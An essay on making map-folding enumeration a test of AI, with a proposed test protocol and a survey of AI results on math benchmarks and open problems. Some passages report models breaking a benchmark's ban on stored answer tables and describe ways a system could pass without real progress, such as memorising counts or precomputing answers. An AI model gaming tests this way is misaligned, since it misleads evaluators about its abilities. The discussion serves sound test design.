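Better programming can help a great deal at first. Lunnon estimated that his final program was a million times faster than his first for a strip of 24 panels. But little more can be gained this way. Liu and colleagues list the foldings of a strip with an algorithm whose average time per folding is constant regardless of the strip's length, and no method that lists every folding can improve on that by more than a constant factor. A method that scales much better has to count foldings without going through them one by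 one, and people who propose map folding as a test of AI have this kind of advance in mind.

### Counting without listing

Such a method exists for strips. Seen from the side, a folded strip is a curve that winds back and forth, and a straight line drawn down through the stack crosses it once for each panel. Mathematicians call a closed curve of this sort a meander. Foldings with panel 1 on top correspond to a related curve, the semi-meander, in which the line has an end and the curve may wind around it.

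In *A transfer matrix approach to the enumeration of plane meanders*, Jensen counted these curves by moving a boundary along the line, one crossing at a time. The boundary cuts the unfinished curve, leaving loose ends. How the curve can continue depends only on which loose ends are already joined behind the boundary and how many are below the line. Jensen called this information a signature. Many unfinished curves have the same signature, so the program stores each signature once, along with the number of curves that share it.

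In the simplest case, the curve has crossed the line once and has two loose ends, one above the line and one below, which are joined behind the boundary. At the second crossing, the upper end can move below the line, the lower end can move above it, or a new loop can start. The two ends can't join yet, because that would close the curve too early. If the upper end moved down, one end can move back up at the third crossing, again leaving one end above the line and one below. The mirror image of this path leads to the same signature, so the program stores that signature once with a count of two instead of following two curves separately. Joining the ends at the fourth crossing completes both curves, which are the only two closed meanders with four crossings.

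At each step, the program finds the count for each new signature by adding up the counts of all the old signatures that lead to it. This is called a transfer-matrix method, because you could write the steps from old signatures to new ones as a matrix, a table of numbers. The number of signatures still grows exponentially, but much more slowly than the number of curves. *Enumerations of plane meanders* estimates that the work grows by a factor of about 2.5 per term.

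Direct counting had reached semi-meanders with 29 crossings, and Jensen reached 45. A strip of 45 panels has more than 10^22 foldings. Counting them one by one at the speed of the seven-by-seven computation above would take hundreds of thousands of years.

Finding a small signature is much harder for maps. When you sweep down through a folded strip, the panels you have passed form chains, each with at most two loose ends, and you can forget everything in the middle of a chain. In a map, the panels you have passed form patches, and a patch can have open creases all along its edge, on all four sides of the stack. The patches must also fit together into a rectangle. A signature would therefore have to record the outline of each patch and which open crease belongs where, and there may be so many outlines that few unfinished stacks share a signature.

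You could instead sweep across the folded sheet from side to side. Eppstein has an algorithm of roughly this type that tests whether a sheet can fold flat, and it works well if only a few layers overlap at any point. But all the panels of a map land on the same square, so the program would have to consider the order of the whole stack at once, and the running time of Eppstein's algorithm grows with the factorial of the number of layers.

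None of this proves that a fast method is impossible. Eppstein proved that counting folded states is #P-complete for a different model, in which squares of paper are hinged to a tabletop. A fast method for that problem would also give fast methods for a huge range of other counting problems, so most computer scientists would not expect one to exist. The proof does not apply to maps, which are much more regular.

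### Deciding whether given creases can fold flat

Another open question about folding maps is easy to confuse with counting. The question is whether a map can be folded flat with every crease segment folded as marked, either as a mountain, which forms a ridge, or as a valley, which forms a trough. The answer is yes or no, whereas the folding count covers every possible marking and every order of the layers.

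A strip of equal panels can always be folded flat as marked. David Eppstein's blog post *Flat folding and map folding* (11011110, 2023) explains that you can fold the end panel over, treat it and the panel it lands on as one, and repeat. For maps with two rows, Thomas Morgan's 2012 MIT master's thesis gave a method whose running time grows with the ninth power of the number of columns. Nobody knows whether there is a fast method for three or more rows, which Eppstein calls a major open problem.

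The map problem lies between two related problems whose difficulty is known. Arkin, Bender and colleagues show in *When Can You Fold a Map?* that the question becomes easy if you allow only simple folds, each of which turns one or more layers over along a straight line. They also cite a proof that the question is NP-hard for general origami patterns, which means a fast method for answering it would give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

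A marking of the creases as ridges or troughs is easy to test at each point where four panels meet. Maekawa's theorem, as ThatsMaths explains, requires three of the four creases there to be ridges and one a trough, or the reverse. For a two-by-two map, eight of the 16 possible markings pass, and each gives exactly one of the eight foldings. Passing doesn't guarantee that a larger map will fold flat. *On random locally flat-foldable origami* (2025) describes the smallest known exception, a two-by-five map with a marking that passes at every point but can't be folded flat.

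Such exceptions become common as maps grow. Each meeting point halves the number of markings that pass, so a map with N panels has 2^(N−1) passing markings. For a seven-by-seven map this is about 281 trillion, but the map has only 130 trillion foldings. Each folding produces only one marking, so more than half of the markings that pass the test can't fold flat. *On random locally flat-foldable origami* proves that, for maps with at least three rows and six columns, the chance that a random passing marking works shrinks exponentially with the number of panels.

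A marking that can be folded flat may have more than one folding. *Counting mountain-valley assignments for flat folds* (2014) therefore warns that counting markings is not the same as counting foldings. In a strip of four, the alternating markings have one folding each, the markings with all three creases the same have three, and the rest have two. Fofonov counted the foldings of maps with two rows and an even number of columns, at least four, where the marks repeat every two creases. Depending on the marking, such a map with ten columns has 0, 1, 17 or 25 foldings.

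A fast solution to either problem could therefore leave the other unsolved. You can't work out from a map's total count whether a particular marking works. And even if you could instantly decide whether any marking works, you would still have 281 trillion markings to try for a seven-by-seven map, and you would not know how many foldings each one had.

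## Turning map folding into a test of AI

A challenge to find "a fast exact solution" to map folding could mean at least five things, ranging from a routine programming job to a major theorem. Nobody seems to have published rules for such a test, or a record of an AI system taking it. The closest thing is a hobby project that the programmer Johno Whitaker described in his GitHub notes. He wanted the eight-by-eight count, so he had OpenAI's o1 model convert an existing Java program into C. He stopped after the seven-by-seven run, which took 42 hours, and left the eight-by-eight count to others.

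### What would count as success

The easiest goal is faster code for the known method. Whitaker says his program splits the work unevenly between processors, so there is some room to speed it up. A version 100 times as fast would cut the eight-by-eight computation on his machine from between five and nine years to a few weeks, though the nine-by-nine count would still take decades. Success would show that a system can program well, which few people now dispute.

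A thousand machines could find the eight-by-eight count in a few days with the existing method, so the number would mainly be evidence that someone had paid for the computing time. An AI agent that rented the machines, divided up the job and dealt with the crashes would show that it can run a large project, but not that it has discovered anything about folding. The count would still be a welcome addition to Sloane's table, which carries the label "more", used by the OEIS to ask for further terms.

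An algorithm with a smaller growth rate would be a mathematical advance. With the known method, the work grows more than a thousandfold from the seven-by-seven map (49 panels) to the eight-by-eight map (64 panels). If each extra panel increased the work by only 30%, the total increase would be about 51-fold.

Jensen's method for meanders was an improvement of this kind. For closed meanders, each additional term took about 2.5 times as much work as the one before, down from about 12 times. Other researchers had used about 100 years of processor time on a Cray supercomputer to count semi-meanders. Jensen's program could do the equivalent calculations in about 15 minutes on a workstation, but it needed more memory because it had to store every signature. An AI system would need to find a similarly compact signature for maps.

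A polynomial-time algorithm would be better still. Its running time would grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of panels. If that power were six, the eight-by-eight map would take only about five times as long as the seven-by-seven map. The algorithm would also settle the same question for strips of stamps.

There is no strong reason to think such an algorithm exists. Even the yes-or-no question about marked creases is unsolved for maps with three or more rows. Eppstein explains on his blog, 11011110, that Morgan's method for two rows relies on the crease between them, because how that one line folds flat contains all the information needed. A map with three rows has two such creases, and the method doesn't extend to them.

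The last possibility is a proof that no fast algorithm exists. A computer can quickly check one proposed stack, so the folding count belongs to the class of counting problems called #P. Proving that the count has no polynomial-time algorithm would show that some problems in #P have no fast solution. Complexity theorists have long believed this, but it is closely related to P ≠ NP and looks about as hard to prove. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026, but that result doesn't settle the question for ordinary programs.

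A proof could also be conditional, showing that a fast algorithm for counting a map's foldings would give fast algorithms for other hard problems. Researchers usually do this by translating every instance of a hard problem into an instance of the new one. That is difficult here because the number of foldings depends only on how many rows and columns the map has, and those two numbers leave almost no room to encode another problem.

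Many conditional results also rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. A system that used the hypothesis to rule out a fast folding algorithm would now have proved nothing about folding.

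### Why a count is hard to check

If a system produced a Hadamard matrix, you could check it by comparing its rows. You couldn't check a count so directly if the system gave an 18-digit number of foldings for the eight-by-eight map. The system could list a billion different foldings, and a computer could confirm that each is valid, but this would prove only that the true count is at least a billion. Nobody knows of a short proof that would show the system had counted every folding exactly once.

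Running the system's program on maps whose counts are already known is a weak check, because a wrong formula can match them all. A polynomial of degree six can pass through any seven points, including the seven known counts for square maps. That polynomial gives 907,059,402,316,593 for the eight-by-eight map, which is probably more than 100 times too small. Matches like this are common enough that the OEIS has a section called "Sequences Which Agree For a Long Time".

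A divisibility check shows that formula is wrong. Swapping the rows and columns of a square map turns each folding into another. For maps of three by three or larger, this doubles the usual divisor of the count from twice the number of panels to four times, and all five known counts for these maps are multiples of it. The eight-by-eight count must therefore be a multiple of 256, but the formula gives an odd number.

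A random wrong number would pass this check once in 256 times, but errors in real programs aren't random. A program that counts one folding from each group and multiplies at the end will pass even if it miscounts the groups.

A rough estimate of the true count protects better against large errors. Donald Knuth described a way to get one in the 1970s. You build a stack by Lunnon's method, but at each step you choose one of the allowed gaps at random and write down how many there were. Then you multiply these numbers, scoring zero if you reach a dead end. The average over many attempts approaches the number of foldings with panel 1 on top. For a two-by-three map, an attempt gives 6 a third of the time and 12 otherwise, so the average is 10, the correct number.

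An estimate would reveal some errors that appear only on large maps. To save memory, Jensen's program worked with remainders after division by primes just below 2^30, and reconstructed the full counts at the end. The reconstruction is correct only if the product of the primes is larger than the count. A map-folding program that used two such primes could handle counts up to about 1.15 × 10^18, which should be enough for the eight-by-eight map. For the nine-by-nine map, it would print a number probably at least 100 times too small, with no warning.

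A program could match every known value, pass the divisibility check and agree closely with the estimate, but still miss one folding in a million because of a rare arrangement that first occurs in maps larger than anyone has counted.

To find an error like that, you need a second, independently written program. In *RFE July 2026* (2026), a discussion thread about a different OEIS sequence, one contributor checked a published table in two ways. He built a direct count from the original author's verbal description instead of the equations, and it reproduced the first 14 terms. A separate method based on symmetry matched all 25.

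Whitaker's seven-by-seven result is a much weaker confirmation of the published count. His program was a translation of one by Sean Irvine, who had added that count to the OEIS, and Irvine's was a translation of Lunnon's. A mistake in Lunnon's logic could have passed through both translations.

A proof that the program gives the right count for every map would be better than any number of test runs, especially a proof in Lean. Lean can check that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but a person still has to check that the definitions describe map folding and that the program in the proof is the one that ran. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that, in a similar case, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem did not match the accompanying paper, although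 Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. For map folding, the system would also have to prove how the running time grows, because a correct program can still be slow.

### Passing without a new idea

The seven known square counts are in the OEIS, so a system may have memorised them. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks*, O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by asking models to write programs that generate 1,000 OEIS sequences within a time limit, and banning tables of stored values. Models broke this rule more often on hard sequences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, did so on 2.8% of the recent sequences labelled easy and 37.6% of those labelled hard. O'Malley and colleagues used another language model to find the stored tables, and it agreed with a human judge 95% of the time.

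A system could also adapt public code. Hunter Hogan's mapFolding package on PyPI includes handmade algorithms for maps and meanders, tools for transforming them and a set of tests. Hogan says anyone can test their own algorithm by adding 3 to 25 lines of code. A system that downloaded the package and made it run faster would have done something useful, but an observer might credit it with Hogan's ideas.

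The remaining shortcut is to buy more computing power, either when the program runs or beforehand. A system with a large budget could work out the counts for all the maps a tester is likely to choose and store them in its program. Limiting the program's length wouldn't do much to prevent this, since the answers for 50 maps would fit on one page.

Claims about speed need as much care as claims about the count. In July 2026 Ruud van Tol described on an OEIS mailing list using an AI tool to write code for another sequence, under a rule against approximation and brute force. In the thread, *benchmarking some AI*, van Tol (2026) said such tools had mostly been good typing assistants for him. Another member said his own AI system had put their two algorithms in the same class for running time, but that he had not verified or tested this. The same member was more careful when he compared his own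 work with a competitor's on a related sequence. Before timing the two programs, he had the competitor's Python code converted to C++, the language of his own.

### A sample protocol

Here is one way to test for a smaller growth rate while closing these shortcuts:

1. The tester gives the system everything useful that is already public, including the known counts, Hogan's package and Jensen's paper. The system then works offline. It gains nothing by remembering this material, because it has to improve on it.
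2. The tester secretly chooses several maps whose counts nobody has published, such as six-by-seven and seven-by-eight maps if those are still unlisted, and computes the answers with the known method. On a machine like Whitaker's, the smaller of these should take an hour or two and the larger roughly two months.
3. Before the test, the tester publishes a cryptographic hash of the answers. This is a short code that would no longer match if the tester changed an answer later.
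4. While it develops its program, the system may use up to 1,000 core-hours of ordinary computing, meaning the work of one processor core for 1,000 hours. The seven-by-eight count would take about 17,000 core-hours with the known method, so the system can't compute it in advance that way.
5. The system submits its final program. The tester runs it on one 12-core machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, and allows 24 hours for each map. Every count must be exactly right.
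6. The tester compares the running times. A program that counts foldings one by one should take about 1,200 times as long for the seven-by-eight map as for the six-by-seven map, however good the code is. To pass, the system's program must show a much smaller increase.
7. The system explains in writing why its method works and how its running time grows. A programmer who hasn't seen the code then writes a new program from the explanation, and the two programs must agree on further maps, including the eight-by-eight map if it is within reach.

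The test compares running times on two maps because a time limit alone can't distinguish a better algorithm from better code. A program that counts the foldings of the seven-by-eight map in an hour is roughly 1,500 times as fast as Whitaker's, but careful programming might account for some of that. A small increase in running time between the two maps is harder to achieve with better code alone. It still doesn't prove that the growth rate stays low for much larger maps, so the written explanation has to argue that it does.

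The written explanation also provides the independent program needed for a count, and it lets other people learn from the result. They can't rely on an AI system to point out what matters. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a long OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication that included an intermediate result about circuits that researchers had sought since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced it. Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed it while reading the paper, which Zamir found hard to follow.

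The timed run should be optional for a polynomial-time algorithm or a proof that none exists. A polynomial-time algorithm may be too slow to be practical on every map that a computer can handle, and a proof of impossibility doesn't produce a program. A tester should judge either result by its proof, preferably one written in Lean.

### Faster Fourier transforms and multiplication

In October and November 2026, AI systems found new algorithms for two of the most thoroughly studied problems in computing. One is the discrete Fourier transform, which takes N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and computes how much of each frequency the signal contains. The obvious method takes about N² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N.

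Some later work by people reduced the constant factor but left the growth rate the same, as quicker code would for map folding. Alman and Rao's method, in *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*, computes the discrete Fourier transform with about 3.75 N log N arithmetic operations, compared with 5 N log N for Cooley and Tukey's method.

The other problem is multiplying two very long whole numbers. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2021) gives a method whose running time grows as n log n, where n is the number of digits. The method turns the multiplication into a collection of Fourier transforms.

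On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released algorithms by an internal model that slightly beat n log n for both the Fourier transform and integer multiplication. Cook (2026) writes in *Faster Fourier Transform* that the fast Fourier transform is no longer the fastest method "in some VERY theoretical sense". In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi quotes a commentator who called the integer multiplication result probably the most shocking of the release, but not a practical one.

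A second Fourier paper followed on 24 November. It shows that the minimum number of operations is about N√(log N) for linear circuits, in which each step multiplies two available values by chosen constants and adds the results (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*).

The new construction shares work between outputs, predicts many values with little computation and then corrects the errors. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* also outlines the proof that no circuit can be smaller than a constant times N√(log N). A smaller circuit would require the Fourier transform to split into one part with few connections between inputs and outputs and another built from few independent combinations of the inputs, which is impossible. It is still unknown whether a circuit can match the lower bound to within a constant factor,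 because the construction only gets arbitrarily close to the square root.

OpenAI proved both bounds in Lean, and Maier reports that one outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof. A formal proof suits this result because no test run could show that every possible circuit needs a certain number of steps.

The improvement is small at any practical size. For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method would need roughly 4.5 times fewer operations if the constants were equal. For a trillion samples, the factor would be about 6. Methods like this usually have much larger constants, which can easily cancel out such a gain. All these algorithms would probably have failed a timed run like the one in the sample protocol, although the proofs are sound and the results surprised experts.

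OpenAI released another lower bound the same day, for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. This one surprised Aaronson even more. The best possible exponent turned out to be 9/4, and he had never expected proving that it was above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. It would now be rash to assume that AI can't prove lower bounds for map folding.

### What a map-folding success would add

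Since October 2026, nobody has needed map folding to show that an AI system can find an algorithm that human experts had missed. Somebody who accepted the Fourier and multiplication results already believes this, so a better way to count foldings would change their view very little. Somebody who dismissed those results because they make no practical difference might find map folding more persuasive, because an algorithm with a smaller growth rate could produce exact counts for maps far beyond the reach of the known method, and anyone could run the program.

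Another advantage of the test would be that someone had chosen the problem in advance. The October results came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company has not said which ones the model failed to solve. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a folding problem was among the failures. A single task that an outsider names beforehand avoids this uncertainty, as long as the tester reports the result whether or not the model succeeds.

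On the other hand, success at map folding would be weaker evidence that the system can solve problems that experts have tried hard to solve and failed. The fast Fourier transform is in every mobile phone and MRI scanner, so people have had good reasons to look for improvements since 1965. Far fewer people have tried to count map foldings quickly, and anyone who spent a few months on the problem might have found a good idea. A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm exists would be stronger evidence, because it would have to cover every possible program, whereas the Fourier lower bound covers only linear circuits.

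How much you can learn from a failure also depends on the goal. If a system with a good budget couldn't speed up Whitaker's program, that would be strong evidence against its programming ability, because the task is clearly possible. You would learn less if it failed to find an algorithm with a smaller growth rate, and almost nothing if it failed to find a polynomial-time one, since both may be impossible.

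## Open mathematical problems with automatic checking

You can hardly check a claimed folding count for an eight-by-eight map without counting again. Other open problems have answers that are just as hard to find, but that a computer can check in seconds. Epoch AI collected some of these into a test called FrontierMath: Open Problems and released a pilot version with 14 problems in January 2026.

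### Choosing and rating the problems

Professional mathematicians proposed problems from their own research that people had tried and failed to solve. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* launch post, their estimates of how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem range from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the person best placed to solve each problem would need to have a 50% chance of solving it. These guesses range from a few weeks to as much as ten years, and the mathematicians warned that the guesses might be no better than noise.

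Each problem has one of four importance ratings. The definitions below are Epoch AI's from July 2026, and the examples come from the launch post.

| Rating | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least 10 years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it | Networks that would establish a bound on certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy to produce work of this calibre regularly | A family of surfaces with as many singular points as you like |
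| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | A polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know | A method for deciding whether you can undo a knot by passing the string through itself once |

Every problem has its own verifier. If the problem asks for a single object, such as the polynomial, the verifier tests whether the object has the required property. Some problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can check them all. For these, the system must submit an algorithm, which the verifier runs on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a blind search. Passing this test is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but doesn't prove it.

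Epoch AI tests the verifiers on easier, already solved variants of the problems. The variants also help to interpret a model's failure on an open problem. At launch, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the variants, so they could follow the instructions and had the background knowledge. They showed little promise on the open problems, and sometimes they identified a problem as open and gave up.

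A system may also fail because the object it was asked to find doesn't exist. A verifier can confirm that a proposed object works, but not that none exists. Epoch AI estimated in July that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. In a set of 50, even a perfect system would fail between 5 and 20 problems.

### Checking a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows

To check a Hadamard matrix, H, you multiply this grid of 1s and −1s by its transpose, Hᵀ, which is the same grid with its rows turned into columns. If H has 668 rows, it passes when

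H × Hᵀ = 668 × I

Here I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and 0s everywhere else. To get each entry of the product, you multiply two rows of H place by place and add the results.

A matrix with four rows shows how this works:

- Row 1: 1, 1, 1, 1
- Row 2: 1, −1, 1, −1
- Row 3: 1, 1, −1, −1
- Row 4: 1, −1, −1, 1

Rows 2 and 3 give 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and every other pair of different rows also gives 0. Any row multiplied by itself gives 4. The product therefore has 4s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so the matrix passes.

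With 668 rows, a row multiplied by itself always gives 668. Two different rows score 1 wherever they agree and −1 wherever they differ, so they give 0 only if they agree in exactly 334 places. The whole multiplication takes about 298 million steps, which a modern computer can do quickly. If a single sign is wrong in an otherwise correct matrix, that row's total with each of the other 667 rows changes by 2, and all 667 pairs fail.

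Finding the matrix is much harder than checking it. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, a number with more than 134,000 digits, and the standard shortcuts don't work for 668. One of them doubles the number of rows in a smaller Hadamard matrix, for example from 12 to 24. But half of 668 is 334, which isn't a multiple of four, and the number of rows in any Hadamard matrix with more than two rows must be. Another starts from a suitable prime number and gives a matrix with one more row than the prime, but 667 isn't prime, since it equals 23 × 29.

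Until August 2026, 668 was the smallest multiple of four with no known Hadamard matrix of that order, according to *Constructing Hadamard matrices* (Cook, 2026). Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic researcher who announced the solution, said that he and his collaborators had also found matrices for every other missing order below 2,000.

Alpöge posted the matrix on social media as rows of plus and minus signs. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, describes checking it on a phone with about 20 lines of code. He rejects the complaint that the post contained no proof, because the matrix is the proof. He has more sympathy for the complaint that the matrix reveals almost nothing about how it was found. He guesses that the method was some mixture of new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing, and a program that kept improving a candidate until it was exact.

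The matrix is evidence of insight by Claude, the model that shared the credit, if it came mostly from new ideas that Claude had, but mainly evidence of good engineering if it came mostly from a long search. The multiplication comes out the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### The first solution and the later removals

The first AI solution that Epoch AI announced came in March 2026. In 2019, Will Brian and Paul Larson had published a conjecture about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points, but they couldn't prove it then or in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian had wondered whether the approach used in the solution might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. He planned to publish the result.

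A reader who commented on the announcement compared the model to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. The comparison implied that Barreto and Price had kept prompting until the right answer came out. Epoch AI then ran three models four times each in its own standard scaffold. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that Opus 4.6 solved the problem once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 twice each. These results are good evidence against the comparison, provided the models hadn't found the published solution.

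The test grew to 50 problems by 31 July, but problems also left it. Epoch AI removed five for faults between its launch and September:

- **March:** one problem, because no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. An AI system had produced a solution, which people then developed further.
- **July:** the knot problem and a problem about surfaces with many singularities, because their verifiers might miss correct solutions.
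- **July:** the hypergraph problem, because in hindsight it was not notable enough.
- **Later:** a problem that asked for a counterexample, because Epoch AI was no longer confident that one exists that is small enough for the verifier to check.

The launch post had used the knot problem as its example of a breakthrough. The problem's verifier could test a submitted method on only a limited number of knots, and a correct method might, for instance, be too slow to finish.

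### Correcting errors or moving the goalposts

Three of the removals were clearly corrections. Nobody had solved those problems, so removing them erased no AI successes. If anything, the removals made the test fairer to AI systems, which might otherwise have had a correct answer marked wrong or searched for an answer they could not find.

The other two are harder to defend, because AI systems had solved both problems. Under the July definition, even the lowest rating requires that a problem be at least 10 years old and that two independent teams have tried and failed to solve it. The hypergraph conjecture was about seven years old, and the failed attempts Epoch AI described were by the two people who posed it. In January, the lowest rating had meant only a result of moderate interest within a subfield. Epoch AI seems to have made the standard stricter after an AI system had met it. In the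 document that contains the new definition, Epoch AI wrote that downgrading a problem once somebody had solved it would be disappointing.

In Epoch AI's favour, its reasons for lowering the rating, that the conjecture was young and few people had worked on it, were just as true before GPT-5.4 Pro solved it. Epoch AI also announced the change publicly. It is fairest to record both that AI solved a problem in March 2026 that two specialists had failed to solve for years, and that the problem mattered less than its first rating suggested. By July the rating mattered little anyway, because an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem of Erdős's, in May.

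Epoch AI had tried to prevent this sort of argument. Its launch post described the test as essentially a preregistration of how interesting the problems were, and listed five circumstances in which it might qualify a future success:

1. **Collaboration.** People may have contributed the main idea, as later became an issue with the M23 problem.
2. **Prior art.** An overlooked result may have already done most of the work, as has happened with some Erdős problems.
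3. **Conventional computing.** A company may have spent a month of supercomputer time on a well-designed search.
4. **A faulty verifier.** It may accept an answer that falls short of what the mathematician wanted.
5. **A biased sample.** AI may be unusually good at the kind of problem that a program can check.

The third of these is the most relevant to the Hadamard matrix. None of them covers a problem that turns out to be unimportant, so they don't justify removing the hypergraph problem. Epoch AI had warned of a verifier fault that would lead it to accept bad answers, but the faults it found in July would have led it to reject good ones.

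### Money and access

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the work. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers from Epoch AI, which uses the money to commission more problems. As of September 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. OpenAI had also funded the original FrontierMath, an earlier Epoch AI benchmark, but Epoch AI says it developed the open problems independently and is their sole owner.

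A buyer can check as many attempts as it likes. It must report any success to Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem, but the published condition doesn't cover failures. That makes the test less useful for one of its purposes, which Epoch AI describes as providing a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. Epoch AI also stopped displaying failed attempts on its website in June. It still runs new models itself, four times on each problem, but it doesn't publish percentage scores for them because it retires problems as people and AI systems solve them.

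### Conjectures that need a Lean proof

Most open problems require a general argument rather than an object, so they don't fit Epoch AI's format. Two related benchmarks require a Lean proof instead. In both, the system can prove or disprove the conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a fair task.

Epoch AI considered using Lean for its open problems but decided against it. Many areas of mathematics still lack the necessary definitions in Lean, and a model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it. Translation can also take a lot of work. The original proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages long, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the paper could cite but nobody had yet written in Lean.

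| | FrontierMath: Open Problems | OEIS Open | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 50 in July 2026 | 492 | 68 |
| Answer | Usually an object or an algorithm | Lean proof or disproof | Lean proof or disproof |
| Who chose them | Mathematicians and an editorial board | A language model | Thomas Bloom |
| Limit per attempt | One million tokens of output | $50 | $300 |
| Best first score | None published | 30% | 3% |

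OEIS Open consists of conjectures about the integer sequences in the OEIS. A team at Google DeepMind asked Gemini, the company's language model, to pick 500 interesting but not famous conjectures from a list of 2,649 and translate them into Lean. Eight dropped out for technical reasons, which left 492. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave several models one attempt at each of these. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. DeepMind's own, much more elaborate system had settled 44.

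Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it settled, not counting failed attempts. If the other 345 attempts all reached the $50 limit, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per settled conjecture. Larger budgets helped. With a $200 limit, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random subset of 100 conjectures. Access to an offline library of mathematics papers made no difference.

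As with map folding, a person still has to check that the Lean statement means what the mathematician meant. Antti Karttunen, a contributor to an OEIS mailing list, found a supposed disproof of a conjecture whose Lean version used one sequence in place of another. Another conjecture was that a certain sequence is defined for every positive whole number. The Lean version covered all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and a model disproved it by choosing zero. Even according to the AI-written summary of the proof, this did not disprove the original conjecture.

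In that discussion, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026), Adamczewski advised members to be sceptical of any conjecture that a model had settled for less than $5. The two faulty ones had cost about a dollar or less. Because the average costs were low, many of the 147 probably cost less than $5 too, although Adamczewski thinks most of the translations are sound. He also ran a second proof checker on Claude's solutions. It rejected five because of a defect in their Lean statements and accepted two that the first checker had run out of resources to verify, which would lower the total to 144.

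Even the sound solutions are hard to interpret, because most of the conjectures have probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the sequence's OEIS page lists no outside reading, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37%. The benchmark is therefore good for comparing models and shows that they can settle open conjectures without help, but it is a poor guide to how they would do on problems that experts have worked on for years.

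### The Erdős conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős was an attempt to fix that. Bloom chose conjectures whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. Of the 68 Lean statements, 50 came from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection that contained 1,642 open conjectures in Lean by May. AI systems translated the rest into Lean, and Bloom checked those translations.

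As described in the first section, GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures within budget and four other models settled none. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, so each success cost roughly $10,000, about 80 times the cost on OEIS Open. The two benchmarks used the same kind of proof and similar software, so the difference in cost is mostly due to the difficulty of the problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom also repeated many of the attempts, and for most of the conjectures the result stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra settled one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures. Three more had one or two successes in three or four attempts.

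People and AI systems had solved 17 of the conjectures by the end of October, many of them in OpenAI's release. This shows how quickly the supply of hard problems can shrink, but it doesn't count as a new score of 25%, because anybody could have solved them, with any budget and any amount of help. None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by then could have learned the solutions in training, because every solution came after June 2026, the latest of those models' published cutoffs. Later models could have learned them, but Epoch AI points out that testers can leave out any conjecture solved before a model's cutoff and compare all the models on the rest.

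### The bias towards concrete objects

The most striking of the Erdős results could not have appeared in FrontierMath: Open Problems. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. Repeated doubling gives a set of n numbers with this property whose largest member is 2^(n−1), and mathematicians had found sets whose largest member is somewhat smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that no fixed fraction works for every such set.

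No single set of numbers could have shown this, because one could always rebut the example by choosing a smaller fraction. So a verifier that accepts only mathematical objects, not proofs, would have had nothing to check. The proof also doesn't indicate how large the sets must be.

Mathematicians on the test's editorial board acknowledge the bias. In the board's commentary for Epoch AI, Dan Romik notes that a verifier could check a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof of it. Bloom adds that solving every problem in the set wouldn't make a system superhuman across all of mathematics, since AI may be particularly well suited to finding constructions.

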